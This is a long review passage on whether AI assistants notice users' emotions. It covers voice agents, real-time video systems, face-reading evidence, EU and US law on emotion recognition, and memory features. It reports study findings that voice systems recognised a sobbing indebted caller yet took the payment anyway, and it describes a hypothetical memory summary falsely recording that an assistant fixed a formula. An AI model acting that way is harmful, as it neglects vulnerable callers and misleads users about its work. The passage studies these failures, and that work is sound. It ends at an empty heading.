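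Three of the four systems could usually identify the crying, fear or sarcasm when the researchers asked about it directly, but these cues did not change what the systems did. The exact rates are uncertain because the study used synthetic callers and only five runs per case, though the decisions were almost completely uniform.

Mangla tested the same problem on a larger scale, with 183 scenarios from 14 sectors and 28 audio systems. In each scenario the words stay the same, but the sound changes, and this changes the right action. In one, a caller in debt offers forty dollars and says it is all the money they have until Friday. If the caller is sobbing, the agent should offer a hardship review instead of taking the payment. The four leading systems all recognised the sobbing, but three took the payment anyway.

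Mangla compared each system with a transcript-based pipeline to tell whether the system used the sound or guessed well from the words. Only 11 of the 23 systems that could take this test used the sound more than the pipeline did. The typical system was no better than the pipeline at choosing the right action when the audio contained a cue.

The leading systems handled alarm much better than quieter states. After recognising panic, gasping or grief, they still took the action the words suggested in 6% of cases, compared with 52% for states such as confusion, resignation and tears over a debt. Mangla chose this grouping after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data, but a weary bookkeeper would belong to the quiet group.

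Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the leading systems' score by only 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, while perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28. This is consistent with Luo's result, because Mangla's callers mostly show strong emotion, and hearing may still be the obstacle when the cue is faint.

An easy remedy is a system prompt rule for what the agent should do when a caller sounds a certain way. On calls with an emotional cue, the leading systems beat the words-only pipeline by 0.33 where their instructions contained such a rule and only matched it where they didn't. Adding the missing rule raised the share of correct actions by 17 percentage points in both models Mangla tried. A spreadsheet assistant's prompt could include a rule to reread the user's earlier messages before offering another formula to someone who sounds impatient.

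General advice works less well. Bartelds and colleagues told the systems to pay attention to the caller's voice and not to act on the words alone. With this instruction, most systems stopped most of the transfers by frightened callers, but the outcome for the crying caller changed in only one run of 20. The systems mentioned the distress more often but still hung up.

Some callers in Mangla's recordings may not sound as intended, because no person rated 247 of the 309 clips that he scored. A Gemini model approved those 247, but in a check it had agreed with people on only a third of the clips. In a separate check, though, listeners picked the intended cue 78% of the time.

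### Training models to use tone

Several teams have trained open models to use more of the sound. Peng and colleagues first used probes to find the layers where acoustic information begins to fade. In Gemma-4 12B, an open Google model, a probe at an early layer identified the higher-pitched of two speech segments with 97.9% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. They then trained a small add-on for the layers where this information fades, using roughly 104,000 questions about 219 hours of audio.

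Accuracy on questions about speaker, emotion and setting rose from 34.7% to 53.6% for Gemma-4 12B and from 56.7% to 69.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The training also included 16,000 questions about content, on which the add-on had to keep the model's answers close to the original ones. With this constraint, accuracy on content questions stayed within one point of its old level. Without it, accuracy fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen. Teaching a model to use tone can therefore weaken its understanding of words unless the training protects it.

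Pang and colleagues changed the language model's input with an add-on that combines the output of several encoder layers, weighting each layer according to the user's question. A question about pitch, for example, can draw more on the layers that still hold acoustic detail. They then trained the model to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one. On VoxParadox, Audio Flamingo 3's overall accuracy rose from 17% to 65%, and its accuracy on the emotion questions rose from 25% to 66%. The researchers kept VoxParadox out of the training data, and the model also improved on a more ordinary benchmark.

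Both methods teach a model to answer questions about a voice, and the commercial systems in Bartelds's study could often do that already. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoOmni*, try to connect the emotion to the reply. Their model takes in sound and video and writes four things in order:

1. a description of the emotional cues, such as a cheerful tone with a frown
2. what the user probably feels and wants
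3. a strategy for responding
4. the reply itself

An error in an early step would spoil the later ones, so Tian and colleagues first train the model only to describe emotion and then train the whole sequence. The system also passes the strategy to the part that speaks, as an explicit instruction about tone. In many current designs, that part gets only internal signals from the language model, so a reassuring sentence can come out flat.

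EmoOmni, with 7 billion parameters, scored about as well as the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni when both used the same speaking component. But another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the scoring and had also written the reasoning examples used in training. The training dialogues came mostly from films and television and contain one reply each. Actors make emotion noticeable to an audience, while people annoyed with software are usually quieter, so this training may not help with the mild irritation in Luo's clips.

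EmoOmni's tests also don't show whether the model still solves a maths problem correctly when the user sounds fed up. Luo and colleagues expect that models that learn to use tone may develop affect-driven drift. A team that trains a model this way can check for drift by running the four versions of each task before and after training, and measuring accuracy and perception on the same clips.

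## Reading the face in real time, and the law on emotion recognition

Most of the voice tests so far gave a model a finished recording and asked for one answer. A colleague sitting beside the bookkeeper would notice trouble earlier, perhaps when she frowned at the second formula, before she typed anything. An assistant can do this only if it takes in sound and video continuously. In 2026, several companies released systems that do at least part of this.

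### Slices of a fifth of a second

Thinking Machines published its alternative to ordinary turn-taking in May 2026. Its model, TML-Interaction-Small, divides a conversation into *micro-turns*, in which it takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and then produces 200 milliseconds of output, often silence. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that, like any language model, it is either reading or writing at any given moment, but it switches so quickly that the user experiences both at once.

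Suppose the bookkeeper shares her microphone and camera with such an assistant and tells it that the total is still zero:

1. While she talks, each slice of input contains a little more of her sentence, and the model produces silence.
2. After her last word, a few slices arrive without speech. The model judges that she has finished and begins to explain a new formula.
3. New input keeps arriving during the explanation. One slice contains a picture of her shaking her head.
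4. In its next slice of output, the model can carry on, stop or ask what is wrong.

A turn-based assistant would miss the third step. The design also needs no separate voice activity detector to detect the end of a turn, because the model learns from the whole stream whether someone is thinking, correcting herself or waiting for an answer. Silence is part of the input too, so the bookkeeper's four minutes of trying things by hand would reach the model as 1,200 slices without speech, which would at least show that she had been quiet for a long time.

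Processing video in real time takes a lot of data. The model cuts each image into patches of 40 by 40 pixels, so a 640 by 480 picture makes 16 × 12 = 192 patches. If the camera sent one such picture per slice, and each patch took up one place in the context window, four minutes of video would fill about 230,000 places. Thinking Machines acknowledges that very long sessions still need careful management. The model could therefore perceive a frown at the start of an hour-long call but not retain it.

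A model that must answer every 200 milliseconds has little time to reason, so Thinking Machines pairs it with a slower background model that works on hard problems while the first model keeps talking. The first model sends the background model the full conversation instead of a single question, which removes one cause of one-shot handling. It then works the result into the conversation at a suitable moment. The company does not specify whether the full conversation includes audio and images, which matters if the background model is to diagnose the formula and also allow for the user's mood.

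### What the speed tests measure

Thinking Machines compared its model with commercial voice systems on several public tests. The second column below gives the delay between the end of the user's turn and the reply. The third gives a score for handling interruptions, murmurs of agreement, background speech and remarks to other people. The last gives accuracy on questions that someone in a video asks aloud while performing an action.

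| System | Delay (seconds) | Handling of interruptions and other speech | Questions about a video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 | 77.8 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | 0.59 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 | 45.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 | 46.8 | 57.5 |
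| GPT-realtime-2.0, highest reasoning | 1.63 | 47.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 2.14 | 39.0 | 59.0 |

The new model is the fastest and by far the best at coping with other speech, but five of the six rivals understood the videos slightly better. Apart from GPT-realtime-1.5, the slower a system was to reply, the more accurately it answered the video questions. The differences are small, and seven systems are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a system that replies quickly has paid close attention.

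The company also adapted three tests in which the model has to speak because of something it sees:

- In the first, the model counts repetitions of an exercise aloud. It passes if its last count is within one of the true number.
- In the second, the model gets a question at the start and must stay quiet until the video shows the answer. A model that never speaks scores 25 out of 100.
- In the third, the model must say "start" and "stop" as a person begins and ends an action.

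The score in the third test is the time the two intervals share, divided by the time they cover together. If a person drinks from second 10 to second 20 and the model marks seconds 12 to 22, the intervals share 8 seconds and cover 12, so the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

According to Thinking Machines, no existing model could meaningfully do any of these tasks. The commercial systems it tried stayed silent or gave wrong answers. Its results are an advance in reacting at the right time, though the company chose the tests and ran the comparison itself.

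None of these tests involves emotion. Anyone watching the video can see when a person picks up a glass, so the researchers can score the model against a correct answer. To test whether a model speaks up when the user becomes frustrated, they would need to know when that happened, and the video alone may not show it.

Deciding when to speak is difficult even without emotion. After each frame, many earlier video models estimate the probability that they should reply, and they reply if it exceeds a threshold set by the developer. According to *MMDuet2* (2025), a badly chosen threshold can leave a model permanently silent or make it repeat itself. *MMDuet2* instead has the model decide in text, after each short batch of frames, whether to reply. The problem would be worse for an assistant that watched for frustration, because users would find being told repeatedly that they look annoyed more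 intrusive than a wrong count of push-ups. Most research on live video is still at the laboratory stage, according to the *JoyAI VL Interaction Report*, which describes a competing system that also decides for itself when to act.

### GPT-Live and the word "tone"

ChatGPT's voice mode can now listen while it talks. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the model behind it with GPT-Live, which is full-duplex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes harder work to a text model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. It can also say "mhmm" while the user is speaking.

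The clearest benefit is that the assistant interrupts people less, which removes one cause of frustration without requiring the assistant to detect it. Older voice modes treated a short silence as the end of a turn and often cut people off. GPT-Live became available to other companies in September, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-learning company Speak found GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems.

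GPT-Live does not see the user. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-Live 1*, lists audio and text as inputs and images and video as unsupported. At launch, ChatGPT users who wanted to share their camera or screen during a voice conversation had to switch to an older voice mode.

OpenAI's documents contain much less about hearing the user's tone than the phrase "natural conversation" might suggest. The September announcement discusses only the assistant's own tone, which developers can set. Its reported tests cover turn-taking, interruptions, delay and success at customer-service tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing, covers subjects such as self-harm and emotional reliance on the assistant, but includes no test of whether the model identifies emotions correctly.

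The closest thing to a statement about frustration is the starter prompt in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, which tells the assistant to acknowledge a frustrated user briefly and turn to the next helpful step. This is sensible advice, and like the rules that helped in Mangla's test calls, it specifies both a state and a response. But OpenAI gives no figure for how often the model notices frustration. A user who swears would probably trigger the rule from the words alone. A weary "still zero, please fix" would be harder to detect, and Luo's experiment did not cover OpenAI's models.

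The murmurs could even make matters worse. They suggest that the assistant is following, but a developer can prompt it to make more or fewer of them whether or not it is. Like the human touches that put off Crolic's angry customers, they may raise expectations, and someone whose problem remains unsolved after three minutes of "mm-hmm" has good reason to feel misled.

### Emma

Nuance Labs, a Seattle start-up, has given its assistant, Emma, a face that reacts while the user talks. The company launched Emma on 9 November 2026, two months after raising $50 million (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*). Emma runs on Nuplex 1.0, a full-duplex model that handles sound and video. Emma's likeness and voice come from the actress Courtney Goffney.

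Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) uses 1,785 questions from the company's own recordings of real conversations to compare when each system began to reply with when the person in the recording did. Nuplex's timing overlapped the human timing by 89%, and the next closest system's by 35%.

The company's chart appears to compare two distributions. The usual way to do this is to sort the reply times into bands and add up the smaller of the two shares in each:

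overlap = Σ min(share of human replies in the band, share of system replies in the band)

Suppose people reply within half a second 50% of the time, between half a second and a second 30% of the time, and later 20% of the time. If a system's shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, the overlap is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90%. The system could get this score without good timing on any particular question, because it could answer quickly where the person had hesitated and hesitate where the person had answered quickly.

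The comparison also favours Nuplex because the recordings belong to the company, and its model may have learned from similar ones. The times for GPT-Live and Gemini Live also include network delay. Still, matching human timing is a better target than raw speed, because an instant reply to a difficult question can seem thoughtless.

Nuance Labs also writes that Emma's own visual cues are part of how the conversation flows, and it lists gaze as a signal for taking turns. The company has published no test of whether Emma reads users' feelings correctly, and it concedes that benchmarks for such systems do not yet capture what users experience. Its discussion of emotion is about the feelings Emma displays, and it cites research on how differently actors portray the same emotion. That research also raises doubts about reading emotion from a user's face.

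### What a face shows

In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the evidence for the common belief that people scowl when angry, frown when sad and smile when happy. They asked whether each expression is *reliable*, meaning it appears most times when someone feels the emotion, and *specific*, meaning it rarely appears when someone does not. They also asked whether the link between expression and emotion holds across cultures.

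They found that the links between facial movements and emotions are better than chance but weak. In the studies they reviewed, people scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry. People also scowl when they concentrate or hear a bad joke. The researchers concluded that nobody can confidently infer an emotion from facial movements alone.

The formula for the precision of a text detector shows what this means for an assistant with a camera. Take the 30% as the recall, and assume that a user is angry 10% of the time and scowls during 10% of her other moments:

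precision = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 25%

Even if an assistant recognised every scowl perfectly, three out of four of its anger flags would be wrong, and it would miss 70% of the user's angry moments. For 80% of its flags to be right, the user would have to scowl less than 1% of the time when not angry, which is unlikely for someone staring at a spreadsheet.

Actors do not portray each emotion with one fixed expression either. Tuan Le Mau, Barrett and colleagues (2021) studied photographs of professional actors who had each received a detailed scenario to portray. One group of people rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and the researchers recorded which facial muscles the actors had moved. Only fear, happiness and surprise, and not anger, had facial patterns that were even moderately reliable and specific. A second group judged the photographs differently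 when they also read the scenarios, so they were relying on the situation as well as the face.

Barrett is the best-known opponent of the idea that each emotion has its own expression, but other researchers read the evidence more favourably. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to label 16 kinds of facial expression in about 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries. Each kind tended to occur in particular situations, and these associations were about 70% the same across world regions. This is compatible with Barrett's view, because expressions can go with situations on average over millions of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment, which is what an assistant needs to know.

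People may smile when a computer frustrates them, which makes their frustration hard to recognize. Ehsan Hoque, Daniel McDuff and Rosalind Picard (2012) asked people to act out frustration, then actually frustrated them with an online form that deleted their answers. In about 90% of the acted cases people didn't smile, but in about 90% of the real cases they did, although they reported being frustrated. People who watched the clips did worse than chance at telling these smiles from delighted ones. A program that tracked how each smile developed over time got 92% right.

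The study was small, and the program had only two kinds of smile to choose between, so that accuracy would not hold in an ordinary video call. It is still the best argument in this area for continuous video, because the smiles differed in how they came and went, which a single screenshot cannot show. The study also suggests that a model trained on acted frustration could mistake the bookkeeper's exasperated smile for satisfaction and offer another formula.

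Tests of AI models on faces have mostly avoided this difficulty. Benjamin Nelson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 could match people at naming emotions posed by actors in photographs. Zheng Lian and colleagues had earlier included faces from films and the web in their tests of GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, which did worse on those faces than classifiers trained for the task. Both results are old as of late 2026, and current models would probably score higher.

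Higher scores may not mean much, however, because of how researchers label natural photographs. AffectNet, one of the most widely used collections, contains pictures found by searching the web for emotional words. Paid annotators chose an emotion for each face, and when two of them labelled the same 36,000 pictures, they agreed on about 61%. Nobody asked the people in the pictures how they felt. A model that does well on such a collection has learned to predict which emotion a stranger would choose. Transcripts have the same weakness when readers label them instead of the users who wrote the messages.

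Video collections vary just as much. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) lists well-known ones made from actors' improvised dialogues, staged reactions, television scenes, podcasts and online monologues. None of these shows a person working quietly at a computer. Artificial faces would be poor substitutes because their expressions tend to be exaggerated and easier to label than those in real posed photographs, according to a 2026 paper by Kramer and colleagues that Nuance Labs cites. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats the way emotion varies with the person and the situation as one of the field's central problems.

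A model that has both the face and the conversation is better placed to judge emotion than one that has the face alone, just as Le Mau's raters judged differently once they knew the scenario. But the bookkeeper had already complained four times in the conversation, so a frown would have added little. A camera or shared screen would have been most useful for showing the assistant the spreadsheet, with its left-aligned dates.

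### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The law also treats reading a screen differently from reading a face. The EU AI Act defines an *emotion recognition system* as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that software derives from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as images of the face.

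The words of a typed message are not biometric data, so a detector that infers anger from "0 AGAIN" falls outside the definition. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions distinguish those words from the way a person types. A program that inferred the bookkeeper's anger from how hard or fast she hit the keys would be using her biometric data.

The Act's introduction also excludes pain and tiredness from the emotions covered. A system that detects a smile, a frown or a raised voice falls under the definition only if it uses them to infer an emotion. An assistant could therefore lower its volume in response to a caller's shouting without counting as an emotion recognition system.

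Voice-native assistants are harder to classify because the definition depends on a system's purpose, and a general voice model processes the sound of speech for many reasons. If a company adds an instruction about what to do when callers *sound* distressed, as Mangla's results would support, it gives the system the purpose of inferring emotion from voice. OpenAI's line about frustrated users is more ambiguous, since the model might respond to the words alone. A company that sells to Europeans would be wise to get legal advice before writing such an instruction.

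### The ban at work and in schools

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only to inference from biometric data, so it does not cover text analysis. The guidelines also define the exceptions narrowly, and general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify.

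Under the guidelines, for example, a call centre may not use software to track its employees' anger through their voices or webcams, but the ban does not stop it from tracking whether its customers sound angry or impatient.

If the bookkeeper's employer in the EU gave her an assistant that read frustration from her face, the ban would probably cover it, even if the only aim was to offer her better formulas. She could legally use the same product at home for her household budget. The distinction is crude, but an employee cannot easily refuse a tool that her employer provides, and a record of how often she looks frustrated could reach her manager.

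Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but regulated. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved some of the dates. According to the law firm Steptoe, it did not change the prohibitions or the August 2026 date for the duty to inform.

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
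| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. The first date comes from Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, and the last from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note on the amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Without the amendments, the high-risk duties would have begun in August 2026. Those duties matter here because the Act treats every emotion recognition system that it does not ban as high-risk, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. Developers of such systems will need to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and document accuracy. The duty to document accuracy could lead to the tests that the makers of these assistants have not published.

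The duty to inform falls on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that put a face-reading assistant on its website would have to tell its customers, even if another company had built it. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that the notice can be written, spoken or an icon, as long as it is clear and arrives no later than a person's first exposure. The duty also covers later analysis, so a company that runs emotion software on recorded calls must tell its callers too. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes are exempt.

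The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the scope of this duty but are not binding. Their examples include a wearable device that infers mood and a game that captures players' expressions, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

### Consent and storage

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people about an emotion recognition system, but whether they also need people's permission depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The firm William Fry notes that the AI Act's notice adds to the information that data protection law already requires. A recording of someone's face or voice is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to process it. The safest basis for reading emotions is usually consent that is specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. Regulators doubt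 that employees can consent freely to their employer's requests.

A 2022 Hungarian case shows how this applies to frustration. Budapest Bank had used software to analyse recordings of customer-service calls, estimate callers' emotional state and decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The bank's purpose was much the same as an attentive assistant's. But it had not properly told callers that software was analysing their voices, and the data protection authority fined it 250 million forints, more than €600,000.

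Reading a customer's face and storing the video are partly separate choices. An assistant can respond to a shake of the head and delete the video when the call ends. In Thinking Machines' design, the server holds the stream in memory during a session because the model needs the earlier slices, but the method doesn't require the company to keep it afterwards. Companies may also store what the assistant inferred, such as a note that a customer seemed angry at 14:05. The note is also personal data, takes up almost no space and could stay on the customer's record for years, even though the inference may well have been wrong.

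A team needs recordings to find out how often its system misreads people, so deleting them all makes errors harder to measure. A reasonable compromise is to keep recordings only from users who separately agree to it. OpenAI describes a similar approach for its GPT-Live safety tests, which used real conversations from people who had chosen to share their audio, after steps to remove personal details. This is harder with video, because a face identifies its owner and a camera also records passing colleagues who haven't agreed to it.

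### Rules elsewhere

No general U.S. federal law covers emotion recognition, but some states regulate the biometric data it may depend on. The strictest well-known law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. The company must also publish a deletion schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact if that comes sooner. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Courts may disagree about whether a model that looks at a face without identifying anyone has scanned its geometry.

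Texas also requires notice and consent, but only the state's attorney general can sue. A separate Illinois law requires employers that use AI to analyse applicants' video interviews to explain this beforehand, obtain consent, and delete a video within 30 days if the applicant asks.

These laws may already affect which products people can use. Emma is available to adults in the United States, Britain, the EU and Canada, except in Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Texas and Quebec. Skinner (2026), in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, lists these exclusions but doesn't explain them. The most likely explanation is that all five places have rules on biometric data, but Washington, the company's home state, also has such a law and is not excluded.

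China's internet regulator has moved in nearly the opposite direction. In December 2025 it published draft rules for humanlike chatbots that would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions. The draft does not require a camera, so a provider could probably meet these requirements, and stay outside the EU's definition, by analysing only what users type.

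## Remembering the user between conversations

When a chat ends, an assistant normally loses the facts in it and any sign of how the user felt. Memory features prevent this by storing text about the user and adding some of it to the model's input in later conversations. This can save a frustrated user from explaining the same problem again, but it can also introduce outdated facts, irrelevant details and opinions that the assistant shouldn't treat as true.

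### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do it

In the simplest design, the product puts everything it has stored in front of the new question:

input = stored memories + new message

According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of the harm that memories can do, extracted system prompts suggest that the big assistants usually do this at the start of each conversation. Products also keep summaries of past chats and search old conversations, placing the results in the context window.

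ChatGPT creates saved memories when a user asks or when a detail seems useful, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It also keeps updating a broader summary, which can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Claude saves separate topics during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version updated one summary every 24 hours, which didn't help users who gave up on a chat and immediately opened another. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini users can type facts into a settings page or ask it to remember something.

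By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, and it never stores some details, such as criminal history, even on request. None of the three companies' help pages has a rule about moods.

*When to retrieve it.* ChatGPT looks for personal context only when this is likely to improve the reply. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats, and the search appears as a visible step in the conversation. A message like "let's continue where we left off" will probably trigger a search, but pasting in the broken formula again may not. Claude also keeps each project's chats separate, so a search outside a project won't find the chats inside it.

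ChatGPT and Claude revise their memories as new chats come in, and users can correct an entry in the settings or by telling the assistant. In Claude, a correction to a topic applies to every later conversation.

ChatGPT may list the sources of a personalised reply below it, and Gemini may show the label "Your saved info". OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's list can be incomplete, and Google warns that Gemini's label is occasionally wrong.

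Deleting a remembered fact completely takes more work than most users would expect. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can survive after the user deletes the chat it came from. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete its source. If Gemini learned a fact from a connected app, Google tells users to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app.

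### What lasts and what passes

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, sort personal facts by how long they stay true:

- *Stable* facts, such as a profession, last from three months to ten years.
- *Routine* facts last from two days to three weeks but keep recurring.
- *Contested* facts, such as a current project, change over time, so the newest version should replace the old one.
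- *Transient* facts, such as today's lunch, last up to ten days.
- *One-off* facts last from about two weeks to three months and do not recur.

The bookkeeper's anger on Monday is temporary. Her accounting program will keep exporting dates as text until the program changes, and the formulas that failed are worth remembering until the problem is solved.

The same kind of fact can last for years with one person and for days with another. In one study, the content of a fact explained only about 36% of the variation in how long it lasted, so a system also has to consider the user's history.

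Vijayvargiya and Lokesh of Samsung Research America used 909 artificial user histories to test whether systems remember facts while they are true and stop relying on them once they expire. They asked about each fact while it was true and again after it had expired, when the right answer was "Unknown". One method designed to avoid forgetting recalled 82% of the valid facts but never answered "Unknown" for an expired one. Their own system, which stores memories in the model's parameters and lets them fade, averaged 56% over the five classes, compared with 50% for a system that stores memories as text and retrieves them.

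Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, keep memories as text and make them fade at different speeds. When their system ranks stored facts for a new question, the age of a fact reduces its weight:

weight = 0.5^(age in days / half-life)

Facts about projects have a half-life of 12 days, and practical arrangements have one of 4 days. After three days, a project fact keeps 84% of its weight and an arrangement keeps 59%. After a month, they keep 18% and less than 1%. A new value can also replace an old one outright. For example, "moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" does not.

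The system has eleven categories of personal fact and deliberately leaves out emotional state. Mullick and Tüzün argue that a mood affects other memories but is not itself a type of memory.

### The bookkeeper returns on Thursday

Suppose the bookkeeper closes the chat on Monday after the assistant's fifth formula. On Thursday she opens a new one and writes "need the march total for north". A useful record of Monday's chat would contain:

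- *Goal:* the March total for the northern region, which should be around 14,000
- *Data:* dates in column A, exported as text; regions in column B; amounts in column C
- *Already tried:* five SUMIFS formulas, including her own, all of which returned 0
- *Status:* unsolved on Monday, when she left without a working answer

With this in its context window, the model can start with the dates stored as text instead of a sixth SUMIFS formula. She can also check each line and correct any that are wrong.

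A harmful record might read "User is hostile. Prefers SUMIFS. Helped her fix a formula."

Recording a user as "hostile" after one bad afternoon treats a temporary mood as a character trait. The label could make later replies guarded or needlessly apologetic when the user is calm, and anyone who reads the record may believe it. It may also be wrong from the start, since dissatisfaction detectors raise many false alarms.

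She used SUMIFS because she did not know why it was failing, so a stored note that she "prefers SUMIFS" would steer the assistant back to the method that made her angry. An automatic summary could most easily go wrong by saying that the assistant fixed the formula, because she left without objecting to the last reply.

### Should an assistant remember feelings?

The developers of Memory Bear, a commercial memory system, take the opposite view from Mullick and Tüzün. *Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (2026) argues for storing emotions along with their context, intensity, time and the reliability of the source. Its example is the message "I guess that's fine", which looks neutral by itself but can mean something else after repeated disappointments.

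Some evidence suggests that history helps a model interpret such messages. *A-MBER* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge a student's current emotional state after several sessions with a teacher or counsellor. Accuracy was 34% with little or no history, 47% with a long stretch of raw history, 58% with retrieved passages, 69% with a memory product sold by the company that built the test, and 81% with exactly the relevant evidence. The 69% is weaker evidence than the general pattern because the company was evaluating its own product on artificial conversations.

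Memory systems are much worse at noticing that a feeling has changed. *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on artificial histories of about 2,000 turns or more. The systems had to identify emotions, update them, answer questions about past feelings and spot contradictions. The best overall score was 43%, and it fell to 39% on longer histories. The best system at deciding whether a stored emotion needed updating was right only 26% of the time, so one of these systems could easily keep a user labelled "angry" days after the anger had passed.

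GPT-4o-mini was also tested with the entire history and no memory system. It scored 68% overall and caught 91% of the contradictions, while the memory systems caught at most 28% of them. But all five memory systems did better on questions about past feelings. Picking out relevant passages seems to help a model recall an emotion, while noticing a change may require more of the history.

Retrieved memories can also make a model overconfident. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used emotional-support conversations spanning more than a year per artificial user. Retrieving past sessions slightly raised GPT-4o's overall question-answering score, but its score on questions the history couldn't answer fell from 1.67 to 1.30 out of 2. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be more cautious.

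For the bookkeeper, a dated record of events is probably enough. From "Five formulas failed and she left without an answer", the model can infer that she may have little patience for another guess, and the note no longer matters once the total is right. Recording only events also avoids the legal consequences that storing an inferred emotion may have.

### Benchmarks of long-term memory

The best-known benchmark, *LongMemEval* (2024), tests five abilities: finding a fact, combining facts from several chats, reasoning about time, using the latest version of a fact, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. It has 500 questions, each with a history of roughly 40 to 60 chats. LoCoMo, another common test, uses ten long conversations, each spread over many sessions.

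The best systems now answer nearly all of these questions correctly. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, and calls both benchmarks almost saturated. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) ran one system on LongMemEval twice, and it got 479 and 475 of the 500 questions right. When the same AI judge marked the first set of answers again, it changed its verdict on three. A lead of one or two questions therefore means little. Chanhnourack had also used all 500 questions while developing the system, so it might do worse on new ones.

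In one of the questions, a user asks how many different doctors they have visited. The answer is three, and the information needed to work it out is spread over three of 45 past chats. A simple search gave the model ten chats but none of those three, so the model answered that the history recorded no visits. A broader search returned sixteen chats, including the right ones, and the model answered correctly. The user could not have told from the first reply that the search had failed.

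Good retrieval does not guarantee a good answer. Chanhnourack's setups scored from 93 to 479 with the same retrieved material, although some also had different tools or extra context. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored only 58% on LongMemEval with a small model and 66% with a larger one. The larger model did about as well when it received the whole history instead.

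Newer tests are harder. The table compares two systems on each test:

| Test | Main difficulty | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Finding facts in about 50 chats | Agent Zero, 95.6% | Zep, 71.2% |
| LoCoMo | Recalling long conversations | Agent Zero, 93.6% | Zep, 75.1% |
| LifecycleBench | Telling current facts from outdated ones | Fortunate Recall, 76.9% | Mem0, 61% |
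| BEAM | Histories of up to 10 million tokens (word fragments) | Fortunate Recall, 46.8% | Mem0, 32.9% |

Each pair of scores comes from the developers of the higher-scoring system in that pair, and Mullick and Tüzün also created LifecycleBench. Their BEAM result covers 280 questions and may not be the best any system has achieved.

*DynamicMem* (2026) tests memory at five quarterly checkpoints and gives credit only when a system has replaced outdated values. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) uses histories of more than 100 million tokens, but they record AI agents working on websites, so the test has little bearing on how well an assistant remembers a person.

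### How memory makes answers worse

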